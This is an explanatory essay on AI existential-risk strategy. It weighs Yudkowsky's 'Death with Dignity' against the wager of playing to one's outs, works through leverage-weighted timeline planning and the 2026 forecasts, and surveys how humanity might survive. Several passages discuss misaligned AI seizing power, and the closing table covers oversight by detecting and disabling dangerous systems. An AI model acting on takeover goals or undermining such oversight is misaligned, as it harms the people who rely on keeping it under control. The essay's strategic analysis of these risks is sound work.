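*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short reading of the essay, explains what the new unit is for. People who care about survival but think nothing they do gives it a decent chance tend to do nothing, even though some action would still help most. They could try to change their psychology, which is hard. They could change their beliefs by persuading themselves that some plan will probably work. Or they could do what Yudkowsky suggests and change their goal from survival to increasing the log odds of survival. Both of the last two options are risky, but falsely believing that a plan will work requires other false beliefs to support it, and these lead to bad predictions and silly decisions about other things.

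The new goal must be applied carefully when the odds are uncertain. Suppose someone gives 90% to a grim world where the chance of survival is one in a million, and 10% to a hopeful world where it is 50%. One plan would quintuple the odds in the grim world, to about five in a million, and another would raise the chance in the hopeful world from 50% to 55%.

The first plan adds 2.3 bits in the world this person expects, while the second adds only 0.3 bits in a world that probably isn't the real one. Averaged over the two worlds, the first plan adds 2.1 bits and the second 0.03. But the first raises the overall chance of survival by only 0.00036 percentage points, while the second raises it by half a point. Yudkowsky defines dignity in terms of humanity's log odds, which depend on the overall chance, so the second plan is more than a thousand times as dignified. Someone who took "plan for the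 world you expect" to mean "count only the likeliest world" would wrongly choose the first.

Log odds rise whenever probability rises, so anyone who maximises one also maximises the other. Properly applied, the definition therefore gives the same result as the wager's arithmetic. Yudkowsky's objection to the wager must rest on other grounds, and most of the reasons he gave concern how people use it.

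### Assumptions that pile up

He observed that people make Amber's move repeatedly, assuming away each unpleasant fact as they run into it and never keeping count. Suppose a researcher's plan works only if powerful AI arrives late, a particular alignment method succeeds, the leading company adopts it, its rivals follow, and nobody steals the system in the meantime. If each of these has a 20% chance and they are independent, the first assumption leaves 20% of the probability, the second leaves 4%, and all five leave 0.032%. The researcher is then planning for a world with a probability of one in 3,125.

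A plan that raised the chance of survival by 20 percentage points in that world would raise it by 0.0064 points overall. A more ordinary plan that needed only the first assumption, and raised the chance by 5 points when that assumption held, would raise it by 1 point overall, or about 156 times as much.

The assumptions might not be independent. A government that took the danger seriously could delay powerful AI, force companies to adopt the method and protect the system from theft. If the first assumption has a 20% chance and each of the others has a 60% chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 2.6%, which is 81 times what it would be if each had an independent 20% chance. Several of them would also fail together if the government ignored the danger.

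Yudkowsky wrote that if expected value ever justified risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person would get to make exactly one. Expected value doesn't imply that limit, since two independent assumptions with a 90% chance each leave 81% of the probability, while a single assumption with a 1% chance leaves only 1%. His limit is a sensible rule for people who don't keep track of the probabilities. Someone who multiplies them may still find that the plan is the best one available, especially if every route to survival requires some of the same things to go right. Compounding is therefore a much stronger objection to Amber's habit than to the wager.

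### Schemes that look better than they are

Yudkowsky also thought people overrate the schemes themselves. He expected AI alignment to resemble rocket prototyping or computer security, but worse, because it is new, hard to test fully in advance, and subject to forces that expose every weakness. He would give a scheme in such a field perhaps a 50% chance of working in practice if it seemed certain to work, even to him, and no chance if it seemed 40% likely to work.

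These figures are his judgement, and zero is surely an exaggeration, but there is good reason to expect errors in that direction. A desperate person looks through many schemes and keeps the one that seems best, which may seem so because it is good or because the person has missed a flaw. If hardly any good schemes exist, the one they keep probably has a hidden flaw. Yudkowsky expected people in despair to make this mistake, and he offered "die with dignity" partly as a rule for resisting any false hope they had failed to detect.

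A person can correct for this and still accept the wager. If schemes that look 40% likely to work actually work 1% of the time, the person should divide the expected benefit by forty. But a benefit that small may no longer outweigh the scheme's side effects, and Yudkowsky thought desperate schemes usually had bad ones.

### Harm that the doomed world seems to excuse

He expected harm partly because he thought such schemes came from people who brush objections aside by saying that the alternative is certain death. Those objections are often that the scheme would do damage, and the reply doesn't address that. Critics may agree that humanity will probably be lost without the scheme and still be right that it makes things worse.

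Suppose humanity has a 2% chance of surviving, all of it from patient work that other people are doing. A desperate scheme adds 0.01 percentage points but draws away a tenth of the staff doing that work, which cuts the chance from their work to 1.8%. Overall, the chance of survival falls by 0.19 points. The scheme's inventor can truthfully say that humanity was 98% likely to be lost anyway, but the scheme has still reduced the chance of survival by nearly a tenth.

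Yudkowsky applied this to lying as well. An imagined questioner in the essay suggested telling the public there is plenty of hope, to keep people calm and attract money. He answered that if good people lie, nobody can rely on what they say, and they can no longer coordinate with others or among themselves. If an unexpected chance of survival then appeared, they would have to persuade everyone they had deceived to act on it quickly. This argument is about the worlds where action can still succeed, so a supporter of the wager should accept it.

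Yudkowsky also thought that many people shouldn't reason about expected value. When asked why they don't rob a bank and give the money to the poor, some people immediately think of insurance costs, the chance of getting caught, and what happens to a society in which nobody trusts anyone. Others notice only the poor people who would benefit, and treat everything else as an objection to the method. Yudkowsky advised the second group to rely on their ordinary sense of good and bad behaviour. This advice doesn't refute the wager, because a perfect calculation would include every harm. But it is a reason not to offer the wager to people who will do the calculation badly, who may well include people under great stress.

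One of his remarks on ethics is weaker. He said that his ethics were not for sale "at the price point of failure", since no extreme act would save the world. That gives him a reason not to break moral rules only while he believes such acts are useless. Someone who thinks an extreme act would work needs a different reason not to commit it, such as the damage it would do to trust or a moral rule that holds whatever the consequences.

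### Being ready for luck

The argument Yudkowsky called most fundamental is that the worlds where humanity survives are probably those where people faced their situation, improved their poor chances where they could, and still had the resources and good sense to use a stroke of luck when it came. The luck would probably come from a direction nobody had planned for, and someone who had bet everything on one particular miracle would be poorly prepared to notice a different one.

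He didn't expect much luck. When engineers are badly wrong about a rocket, it more often explodes sooner than they feared, and rarely flies straight on the first attempt using half the expected fuel. So he valued work that would be useful under many kinds of surprise, such as understanding the danger more clearly.

Yudkowsky recommends realism because he thinks it helps in the worlds where humanity survives. Whether those worlds are like that is a separate dispute, but his argument only works if they deserve special weight. So he too is choosing actions by their effects in worlds where humanity can survive. He objects to assuming that those worlds contain whatever a favourite plan needs.

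His advice also depends on an accurate picture of reality. Kraus reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, and found its main thesis unproven. Nobody yet knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in seizing power, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. For example, ordinary AI systems might help align stronger ones, or early disruptions might alarm governments into acting. Yudkowsky had told a *New York Times* columnist that the columnist had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, and Kraus considered such confidence premature.

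The difference affects how much effort is worthwhile. If humanity's chance of survival is 0.5%, the slope of the logistic curve is about 0.005. If it is 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the slope is 0.16. A small improvement in log odds would then raise the chance of survival about 32 times as much as Yudkowsky's estimate implies. An overconfident pessimist who tries to be realistic will therefore do too little, just as an overconfident optimist might choose a reckless plan.

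### Acting on hope and coming to believe it

Yudkowsky's objection would be much stronger if people who act on a possibility for long enough start to believe it. Psychologists have studied something similar.

In 1968, Robert Knox and James Inkster reported an experiment at a racetrack. They asked 69 people who were about to place a two-dollar bet, and 72 others who had just placed one, to rate their horse's chance of winning on a seven-point scale. The median rating was 3.48 before betting, corresponding to a "fair" chance, and 4.81 after, corresponding to a "good" one. A second study at another track found a similar difference.

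In a related 1995 study, Shelley Taylor and Peter Gollwitzer had some students weigh whether to make a personal decision and others plan how to carry out one they had already made. The planners then rated themselves more favourably and felt less vulnerable to misfortune than those still deliberating.

Both results suggest that commitment can make people more optimistic, but they fall well short of showing that the wager distorts its followers' judgement. Knox and Inkster compared one group of people before they bet with another group afterwards, and a rating on a seven-point scale isn't a considered probability. A bettor also can't affect the race, whereas a researcher can keep learning and change plans. Taylor and Gollwitzer measured general self-flattery, not forecasts about AI. Commitment might also distort a pessimist's judgement, if the pessimist has staked a career on a treaty or a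 reputation on a prediction of doom.

The experiments give some support to Yudkowsky's suspicion of the phrase "act as if". They also suggest a precaution, because the students who were still deliberating had a more sober view of themselves. Someone who follows the wager could write down the chance of success before committing to a plan, review it at set times, and ask someone with no stake in the plan for a separate estimate. Amber instead invoked the assumption whenever bad news arrived.

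### Whether the two strategies are the same

In theory, if people who play to their outs weight every winnable world by its true probability, and people who seek dignity measure it by humanity's overall odds, both will rank plans in the same order. In that case, Ladish was right that his strategy and Yudkowsky's differ only in state of mind.

The two slogans can still lead people to different mistakes. Someone looking for outs may commit to one plan and forget how many things must go right for it to work. Someone seeking dignity may choose work that would look honourable if humanity died out, whether or not it improves the odds of survival. Parts of Yudkowsky's essay encourage the second mistake. He wrote that it would be more dignified for the managers of an AI project to receive a heroic warning and go ahead anyway than to receive no warning. By his own definition, the warning adds dignity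 only if it has some chance of stopping them.

People also differ in what motivates them. Some readers of the essay were relieved to stop pretending that a plan would work. Others found aiming for dignity emotionally the same as giving up, and doubted they could work as hard for it as for survival. Neither reaction is evidence about the odds of survival, so people can choose whichever slogan keeps them working, as long as it doesn't change their estimates of those odds.

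### What MIRI did next

Yudkowsky predicted in the essay that in the end nobody would listen to the people who understood the danger. He added that listening wouldn't be enough, because if the most careful companies held back, he expected Facebook's AI lab to destroy the world perhaps a year later.

The public was more receptive than MIRI had expected. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had drawn wide attention to AI. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote an article calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and it was the most-read page on *Time*'s website for a week. Chuck Schumer, then leader of the US Senate, opened a forum on AI by asking attendees how likely they thought doomsday was. Meanwhile, MIRI had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. It put policy and public communication ahead of research and sought an international agreement to halt progress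 towards smarter-than-human AI. Such an agreement would have to bind the careless companies as well as the careful ones, which was the problem Yudkowsky had raised in the essay.

MIRI thought this effort was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI described persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development as "the most viable path". Someone can follow the wager in this way without making Amber's mistake. MIRI chose a plan that might make governments more likely to agree, rather than assuming that they would.

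The change also weakens the essay's more extreme claims. Yudkowsky had called survival unattainable, but within two years MIRI was acting on an opening he had largely dismissed. He had urged people to be ready for a surprise of this kind, so MIRI's turn fits his advice. But the surprise came in public opinion, where he had told people to expect nothing, and a group that treated his forecast as settled would have had little reason to try there.

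MIRI still held this position in 2026. In June, MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a daily news service intended to draw in readers who had never thought about extinction. MIRI had by then compared four ways of governing AI and concluded that a global halt was the only one without an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. In July, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), members of MIRI's governance team, set out what a halt would involve in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their proposed agreement combines legal bans on dangerous research with several methods of checking that countries comply. They believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warn that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

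Some of that will may be forming. By the autumn, MIRI wrote that the global conversation on AI had begun, citing calls for a possible slowdown from the heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's first anniversary by giving away a thousand electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting".

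In November, MIRI launched an advertising campaign with a film intended for cinemas. In *rcc's Shortform*, forum user rcc (2026) liked the idea but doubted the film would persuade anyone new to the subject. It appeals to viewers' love of what they stand to lose, but never defines superintelligence or explains why it would threaten those things. Most people already think extinction would be bad, so to bring an agreement closer, MIRI has to convince them that building superintelligence is likely to cause it.

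## The case for weighing every case by its probability and one's influence in it

The wager drops lost cases because effort changes nothing in them. Someone who plans for the expected world concentrates on whichever case is probably real. A third view weights every case by its probability multiplied by its leverage, which is how much a given effort would change the outcome if that case were real. A case then drops out only if its probability or leverage is exactly zero, which is rare outside invented examples.

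Vaniver put this view most clearly in *Weight by Impact*, a short Effective Altruism Forum post from May 2023. Vaniver thought the advice to play to one's outs was half right, because effort matters more in scenarios that could go either way than in those where success or failure is nearly certain. But people often go on to reason as if such a scenario were true. Vaniver wanted them to estimate how plausible each scenario is, separately estimate how far effort could change its outcome, and multiply the two only at the end.

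### Appetite for regulation

Vaniver imagines rating "appetite for AI regulation" on a scale from 0 to 10, with probability falling linearly as the value rises. Leverage, or how much good effort can do, peaks at 5 and falls equally on both sides. If there is too little appetite, any law that passes will be too weak, and if there is a great deal, governments will pass adequate laws without help.

An appetite of 3 offers the same leverage as an appetite of 7 but is more than twice as likely, so it deserves more than twice the weight. A campaigner who looked only at leverage would prepare equally for both and aim at 5. When Vaniver multiplied probability by leverage, the best target moved from 5 to about 4.6, and the low end kept more weight than the high end. Two thirds of the available impact lay between 4 and 6, a range with a probability of only 20%.

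Vaniver gives the leverage curve a scale of 1.5, and the exact figures depend on how that number is read. If it is the scale in the standard formula for a logistic distribution, the peak is at about 4.2 and only about 35% of the impact is between 4 and 6. If it is the steepness of the curve, the peak is at about 4.8 and the share is 64%. Either way, the target moves towards the likelier worlds. The move is small here and would change few campaigns, but Vaniver points out that it grows when the probabilities are more concentrated.

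### What conditioning leaves out

The 20% matters more than the shift. A campaign that works only when appetite is between 4 and 6 has a one in five chance of getting those conditions. A campaigner who conditions on that range will value the plan five times as highly as one who weights it by its probability. Vaniver connects this to Amber's habit of assuming away bad news. In a weighted calculation, each such assumption multiplies the plan's value by another number below one.

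Conditioning also makes it hard to see when to stop and do something else. Vaniver imagines a card player who values a win at $100 and resigning early at $1. That player should resign once the chance of winning falls below 1%. A player who thinks only about the draws that could still win never works out that chance, so they play every lost game to the end.

How to spend a budget also depends on the probability of the winnable case. Someone who puts that probability at 0.05% expects a hundredth of the benefit from the same money as someone who puts it at 5%, and so has far more reason to spend it on mitigation or something unrelated to AI. People overlook this difference when they shorten the wager to "act as if we can win".

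### Checking the hopeless cases

Vaniver also objects that people may have misjudged which cases are hopeless. A planner who has stopped thinking about those cases is unlikely to notice the mistake. If someone puts most of their effort into a world with a 5% probability, and a world with a 10% probability suddenly becomes tractable, the right response may be to drop their current work and switch.

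The value of information is economists' term for the expected benefit of learning something before making a choice. Suppose a team sees two possible worlds worth discussing, with probabilities invented here for illustration. In the first, which has a 5% probability, technical research would raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, so it adds 1 point overall. In the second, which has a 10% probability, countries are racing and research will come too late. The team calls this world hopeless because it believes no country could check whether another was keeping to an agreement.

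An engineer then offers to find out whether inspectors could do it. The team thinks there is a 30% chance that they could. If so, a campaign for an agreement would add 20 points in the second world, which is worth 2 points overall. Launching the campaign without the study would be worth 30% of 2, or 0.6 points, which is less than the 1 point from research, so a team that can't investigate should stick to research. With the study, the team can campaign if the answer is yes and do research if it is no. It can then expect 30% of 2 plus 70% of 1, or 1.3 points, so the information is worth 0.3 points.

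If the study uses a tenth of the budget and everything else shrinks in proportion, the total is 1.17 points, still better than 1. The study stops being worthwhile when the chance of a yes falls below about 11%, so this reasoning doesn't justify investigating every remote possibility. But a team that had conditioned on the first world would value the study at zero whatever the odds, because it concerns a world the team has excluded.

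MIRI reclassified a case in this way when it turned to policy after the public proved more receptive than its staff had expected.

### Influence over short and long timelines

People in the field have applied this method most often to "timelines", their forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive. In 2020, Kokotajlo asked readers of LessWrong what determines whether a person has more influence if timelines are short or if they are long. His own timelines had been getting shorter, and he wondered whether anything besides probability should make him favor plans suited to one or the other. If AI was coming soon, for example, fewer people would have time to work on safety, so each might have more influence.

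Some answers favored giving more weight to an early arrival of the technology, and others to a late one. People already knew which companies would probably build it if it came soon, and some safety researchers already worked there. A war or a collapse in public reasoning might also take away people's influence before a later arrival. In favor of later years, money, skills and knowledge accumulate. One contributor expected to have almost no influence over the next four years and so gave more weight to what came after. Another found something "fishy" in the argument from knowledge, because if AI is close, people already know a good deal about what it will look like, and if it is far off, they may need years just to know as much.

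In *When you plan according to your AI timelines*, Ladish (2023) was inclined to plan around the futures in which alignment eventually succeeds, which lengthened his timelines for some purposes. One reader on LessWrong objected that if people may condition on success, they could just as well condition on failure, since those are the worlds where help is needed. Conditioning on success also gives the most weight to worlds so safe that nobody's help matters.

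The reader proposed weighting each possible arrival date by its probability times (d − d²), where d is the chance of doom if AI arrives then. The factor d − d² is the logistic curve's slope, p(1 − p), with d in place of p, and it is highest when d is 50%. The table uses invented numbers to apply each rule to three periods.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that AI arrives then | 50% | 30% | 20% |
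| Chance of doom if it does | 90% | 50% | 2% |
| Weight if one conditions on success | 13% | 38% | 49% |
| Weight if one conditions on failure | 74% | 25% | 1% |
| Weight by probability and leverage | 36% | 61% | 3% |

Conditioning on success puts about half the effort into the late period, where survival is almost assured anyway. Conditioning on failure puts three quarters of it into the early period, where most efforts will fail. The leverage rule favours the middle period, but still gives more than a third of the weight to the early period because it is the most likely.

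Jackson Wagner reached a similar view by comparing the problem to voting, since a vote matters most in a very close election. Another reader agreed but warned against treating only one future as close. Which futures are close depends on the strategy and on what everyone else does. For example, a treaty campaign could be decisive in some futures where a research programme would be useless, and the reverse could be true in others.

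The d − d² rule assumes that the same effort multiplies the odds of survival by the same factor in every period. That may well be false, because a researcher might have more colleagues, better tools or less access to decision-makers ten years from now.

### The value of the future that survives

Leverage also depends on how good the future would be without a takeover. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a January 2026 research note from Forethought, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor argued that others had neglected this. They compared three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027 (short timelines), 2035 (medium) and 2045 (long). The benefit of preventing a takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future without one. On their scale, a future after a takeover is worth 0 and the best achievable future is worth 1.

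To estimate that value, each of them multiplied the chances of avoiding several other problems that could ruin the future: a handful of people seizing nearly all power, a pandemic or a great war, the people in charge having poor values, or their settling on bad ones too hastily. Each chance is conditional on avoiding the problems before it.

| Chance of | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
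|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Empowering people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| Value of the future without a takeover | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

Their totals differ about fivefold for 2027, mostly because MacAskill is much more pessimistic about people's values. But the comparison needs only the ratio between the two dates, and on this they are closer. Taylor's figures make the future 29% more valuable on medium timelines than on short ones, and MacAskill's make it 54% more valuable. Fast progress in the short case makes a coup easier, they think, which is the main reason it comes out worse. Long timelines come out below medium ones because authoritarian governments,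 China's above all, would probably have more control over the technology by 2045. (Taylor's inputs for 2045 multiply to 0.16, although the published total is 0.14. Medium timelines lead with either figure.)

A person should therefore favour short timelines only if they could cut takeover risk by roughly 30–50% more on short timelines than on medium ones. For example, someone who could cut it by 1 percentage point on medium timelines would need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points on short ones. This comparison treats the two cases as equally likely, so each must still be weighted by its probability.

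MacAskill and Taylor thought that experienced researchers and policymakers who could start at once might well meet this threshold. If AI research is automated by 2027, skilled people will be scarcer than money, and governments will not have had time to take over the work. Funders are in a different position, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars while new organisations are still hiring. On medium timelines, funders could increase their spending gradually, and they might also be able to pay for large numbers of AI researchers that humans still control. If the effective altruism community kept growing at its past rate of 10–25% a year, its money and people would also multiply two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035.

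The advice is different again for people whose work would improve the future after humanity avoids a takeover. Their work is wasted if a takeover happens, and the authors think a takeover is less likely on longer timelines, so they tentatively suggest that these people focus on a 2045 timeline.

MacAskill and Taylor wrote that with a slightly different model, or on a different day, they could easily have found the future most valuable on short timelines, so the difference between 0.21 and 0.27 is not a good reason to change careers. Their more lasting contribution is the extra factor, the value of survival. Two people could agree about the risk of takeover in every year and still put their effort into different years because they disagree about what survival would be worth.

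### Broad timelines and the replies

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argued for considering a wide range of dates for transformative AI. His median was 2038, but his 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years. He thought people were too quick to rule out slow projects. A book takes about five years to have much influence, and he saw a one-in-five chance that transformative AI would arrive sooner. A book therefore kept about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had, and an author whose next-best project was half as good should still write it.

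Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepted the broad distribution in a reply but thought most people should still concentrate on short timelines. He put about 25% on full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. He also thought people had more leverage if timelines were short, because the work is more neglected, they can aim it at a world much like the present one, and the risk is greater. He argued that work for short timelines would also carry over fairly well if AI came later, while work for long timelines tended to be less useful if AI came early.

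Another reader disputed Greenblatt's view that focusing on short timelines generally does little harm if AI turns out to be further off. The reader wrote that Anthropic and others had used the possibility that AI was close as a reason to get to the forefront of the field, and had then pushed it forward. Greenblatt's ranking would hold if this harm were small but might not if it were large, because bringing AI closer makes short timelines more probable as well as more dangerous. A second reply to the objection was that companies would race whatever their justification, but that does not help the donors and supporters who also relied on it.

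### Adjusting a distribution for leverage

In June 2026, Trevor Levin turned these arguments into a procedure in *Timelines to what?* Levin thought people should forecast when the most important decisions about AI will happen, then adjust the forecast for how much their own work would matter at each date. He started with a forecast that Greenblatt had endorsed in conversation, tripled the weight of the years before 2029, cut the weight of the years after 2036 to a third, and rescaled the total to 100%.

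| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage multiplier | Share after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The adjustment can reverse a career decision. Levin imagines someone who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy, which would then make them 40% more effective through 2036. If they plan around a single date at the end of 2033, the options tie, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the effect. With the unadjusted shares, the student gives up 15 units of influence before 2029 and gains 40% of the next 45, which is 18, so the degree is worth taking. After the adjustment, the student gives up 44 units to gain about 17, so the degree is no longer worth taking.

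Levin took the multipliers from a grant-making organisation's internal survey, which asked a slightly different question, and said they were quite possibly "totally wrong". But the multipliers don't have to be accurate to settle the decision about the degree, because skipping it is better as long as work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years. Someone who doubts the factor of three need only judge whether the true figure is above 1.2, which is much easier to do with some confidence.

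A reply to Ladish's question warned that people will be tempted to fudge such calculations to make themselves comfortable. A student who wants to stay at university can choose a multiplier of 1, and one who wants to quit can choose 3. Writing the multiplier down lets other people object to it, though it doesn't prevent the fudging.

### What the forecasts of November 2026 change

The probabilities changed a great deal during 2026. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

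The big revision came on 10 November. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

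All of the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean, roughly, a system that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also put the chance of AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35–65%.

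This evidence changes how likely the early cases are, but by itself it is little guide to what a person could accomplish in them. If someone raises the share of important decisions before 2029 from Levin's 15% to 40%, shrinks the later shares in proportion, and leaves the multipliers unchanged, the adjusted share before 2029 rises from 44% to 74%. The master's degree is then a bad choice even without adjusting for leverage, because the student gives up 40 units to gain about 13. The degree would make sense only if early work had less than a third of the leverage of later work.

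The same goes for the comparison between 2027 and 2035. If MacAskill and Taylor were right in January, the future is still 30–50% more valuable on medium timelines. But if the short case is three times as likely as the medium one, a person who could cut risk by 1 percentage point in 2035 would do as much expected good by cutting it by about half a point in 2027. A funder who could cut risk by 0.8 points in the short case should have favoured 2035 when the two cases were equally likely, but should now favour 2027.

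Some campaigners doubt that such revisions should affect anyone's plans. *Enough about AI timelines* recommends choosing work that is useful on any timeline, such as campaigning for a pause, and talking less about dates. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* offers a way to test this advice. It takes the best schedule under the old forecast and the best schedule under the new one, and scores both by the new forecast. The difference between the scores is the value of the better forecast. That value is zero for a campaigner who would do the same thing next week either way, but large for the student deciding whether to enrol in January.

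In his review of these arguments, *What timelines to act on*, researcher Oscar Delaney adds that switching from short-timeline plans to long ones is easier than the reverse, because someone who prepared too early still has time to change. This is a reason to lean towards early dates, but it applies less to work such as building a community, which takes years of successive steps and can't be rushed at the end.

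All these weights depend on predicting the date, but people can also change it. Lifland and colleagues made their forecast conditional on no deliberate slowdown, and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. One reader of Ord's essay complained that the field puts too much effort into alignment and too little into lengthening timelines. A table of fixed probabilities leaves out the value of work to delay the date.

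Taylor's estimates give a sense of how much a delay could matter. Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 50% on short timelines and 70% on medium ones, and the short case has a probability of 50%. Moving one percentage point of probability from the short case (2027) to the medium one (2035) would then do as much good as cutting takeover risk in the short case by 0.8 of a point. The chances of avoiding a takeover are invented, but on these numbers, a delay would be worth pursuing unless it were very hard to achieve.

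Leverage can still fall as time passes, even if forecasts don't change. When MacAskill and Taylor published their note, almost two years remained until the end of 2027. In December 2026, just over one year remains, so a new research project that needs eighteen months has no leverage in the short case, however probable that case has become.

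## What the worlds in which humanity survives would be like

A plan that matters only if catastrophe can be prevented has to work in the worlds where it can be, so anyone who relies on the wager needs some idea of what those worlds are like. If survival is unlikely, something unexpected must have happened in the worlds where people survive, and it may have changed much else about them. Yudkowsky expects the survivors to be people who faced their situation and were ready to take advantage of good luck, but others picture them differently.

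### How conditioning on survival changes other beliefs

Conditioning on survival changes every belief correlated with it, even one with no obvious link to AI.

A person might be unsure both whether animals matter morally as much as humans and whether anyone can build machines as smart as humans. Both beliefs depend partly on whether humans are special in some way. If they are, animals probably matter less and machines probably can't match us. Humanity is much likelier to survive if such machines are impossible, so assuming survival makes it likelier that humans are special and less likely that animals matter as much. In one calculation based on this example, that assumption lowered credence in animals' equal moral weight from 59% to 34%.

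An example with made-up numbers gives the same result and shows how it arises. Suppose humanity is certain to survive if smart machines are impossible, and has a 5% chance of surviving if they are possible.

| | If humans are special (30%) | If they are not (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that animals matter as much | 10% | 80% |
| Chance that smart machines are impossible | 40% | 5% |
| Chance that humanity survives | 43% | 9.75% |

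Before conditioning on survival, the credence in animals is 59% (30% of 10% plus 70% of 80%). Survival is more than four times as likely if humans are special, so conditioning on it raises the probability that they are special from 30% to 65.4%. This lowers the credence in animals to 34% (65.4% of 10% plus 34.6% of 80%).

This person has learned nothing new about animals, so they have no reason to start eating them. The right figure for deciding whether to eat animals is still 59%. The 34% applies only to plans whose value depends on humanity surviving, such as trying to influence how a later civilisation treats animals.

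The example comes from a dispute about whether to make survival more likely or to make the future better if humanity survives. MacAskill thinks improving the future deserves more attention. If the chance of survival is already 80%, removing all the remaining risk would raise the expected value of the future by only a quarter, while wiser institutions might multiply it. The writer replied that improving the future becomes less attractive when survival is unlikely, because the surviving worlds are then harder to reason about and present trends are a poor guide to them. Humanity might have survived because a small group used AI to seize power, because terrorists destroyed the data centres, or because civilisation collapsed and most knowledge was lost.

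The worlds in which humanity survives also differ more from one another. Suppose governments that behave about as sensibly as expected will let AI cause extinction. Humanity might then survive because governments behaved far better and acted on early warnings, or because they behaved far worse and started a nuclear war over a minor dispute before anyone built the dangerous system. Giving governments more power over AI companies would probably improve the future in the first world and damage it in the second.

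Finally, the writer argued that many of these worlds contain an upheaval that undoes earlier work. If current policy would lead to extinction but people survive, something probably disrupted that policy, along with any careful reforms made to it. The upheaval is less of a problem for prevention work, because prevention work can cause it, and a treaty campaign, for example, doesn't depend on today's policies lasting.

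### Strange luck and ordinary mistakes

Even if survival is unlikely, the worlds in which humanity survives can be ordinary. Training an AI model starts from random numbers. If 1% of the possible starting numbers led to a safe system and the rest to a deadly one, nearly all survivors would live in a world much like ours where one random draw had gone well. The writer acknowledged this exception but expected that, on most views of the risk, stranger surviving worlds would outnumber ordinary ones.

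That seems doubtful, because it leaves out the chance that the pessimist is wrong. Suppose a pessimist is 95% confident in a theory on which only wild luck could save humanity, with a 0.1% chance of survival, and gives the other 5% to a milder theory on which the chance is 50%. Overall survival is then about 2.6%, and 96% of that comes from the milder theory. So if humanity survives, the pessimist probably misjudged the problem. The surviving worlds would look normal to people who already held the milder theory, though they would surprise the pessimist.

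Effort may have made no difference even if humanity survives, because the surviving worlds include some in which humanity would survive whatever people did. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* raises the same doubt about whether the future will be very good. A 10% chance of a very good future can mean that the outcome depends on what people do, or that there is a 90% chance that humanity is effectively doomed and a 10% chance that a good future is almost guaranteed. On the paper's numbers, allowing for this uncertainty makes work to improve the future look about half as promising.

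### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne try to list the worlds in which humanity survives. They start from a two-step argument for doom: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either step fails, and they describe two ways each could fail.

| Story | What happens | Main obstacle | Work it favours |
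|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough | Rapid progress, huge investment, and AI that improves AI | Reducing lesser harms, such as misinformation |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the dangerous research | Developers gain by continuing, while everyone shares the risk | Using accidents to win support for a ban |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has no goal that leads it to destroy humanity | Humans and AI compete for resources and control | Alignment research, and treating AI systems well |
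| Oversight | People detect and disable dangerous systems | Small risks add up over a long time | Tools for monitoring and shutdown |

Survival here means avoiding extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy for a few thousand years. Humans could lose political control to AI, which Christiano would call a takeover, and still count as survivors if they kept a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

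The long time span makes oversight look especially weak. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing catastrophically each year, humanity would have only a 14% chance of lasting 2,000 years, but a 98% chance of lasting 20. Someone worried about the next two decades could therefore rely on oversight much more than the paper suggests, especially if people used that time to look for a more permanent solution.

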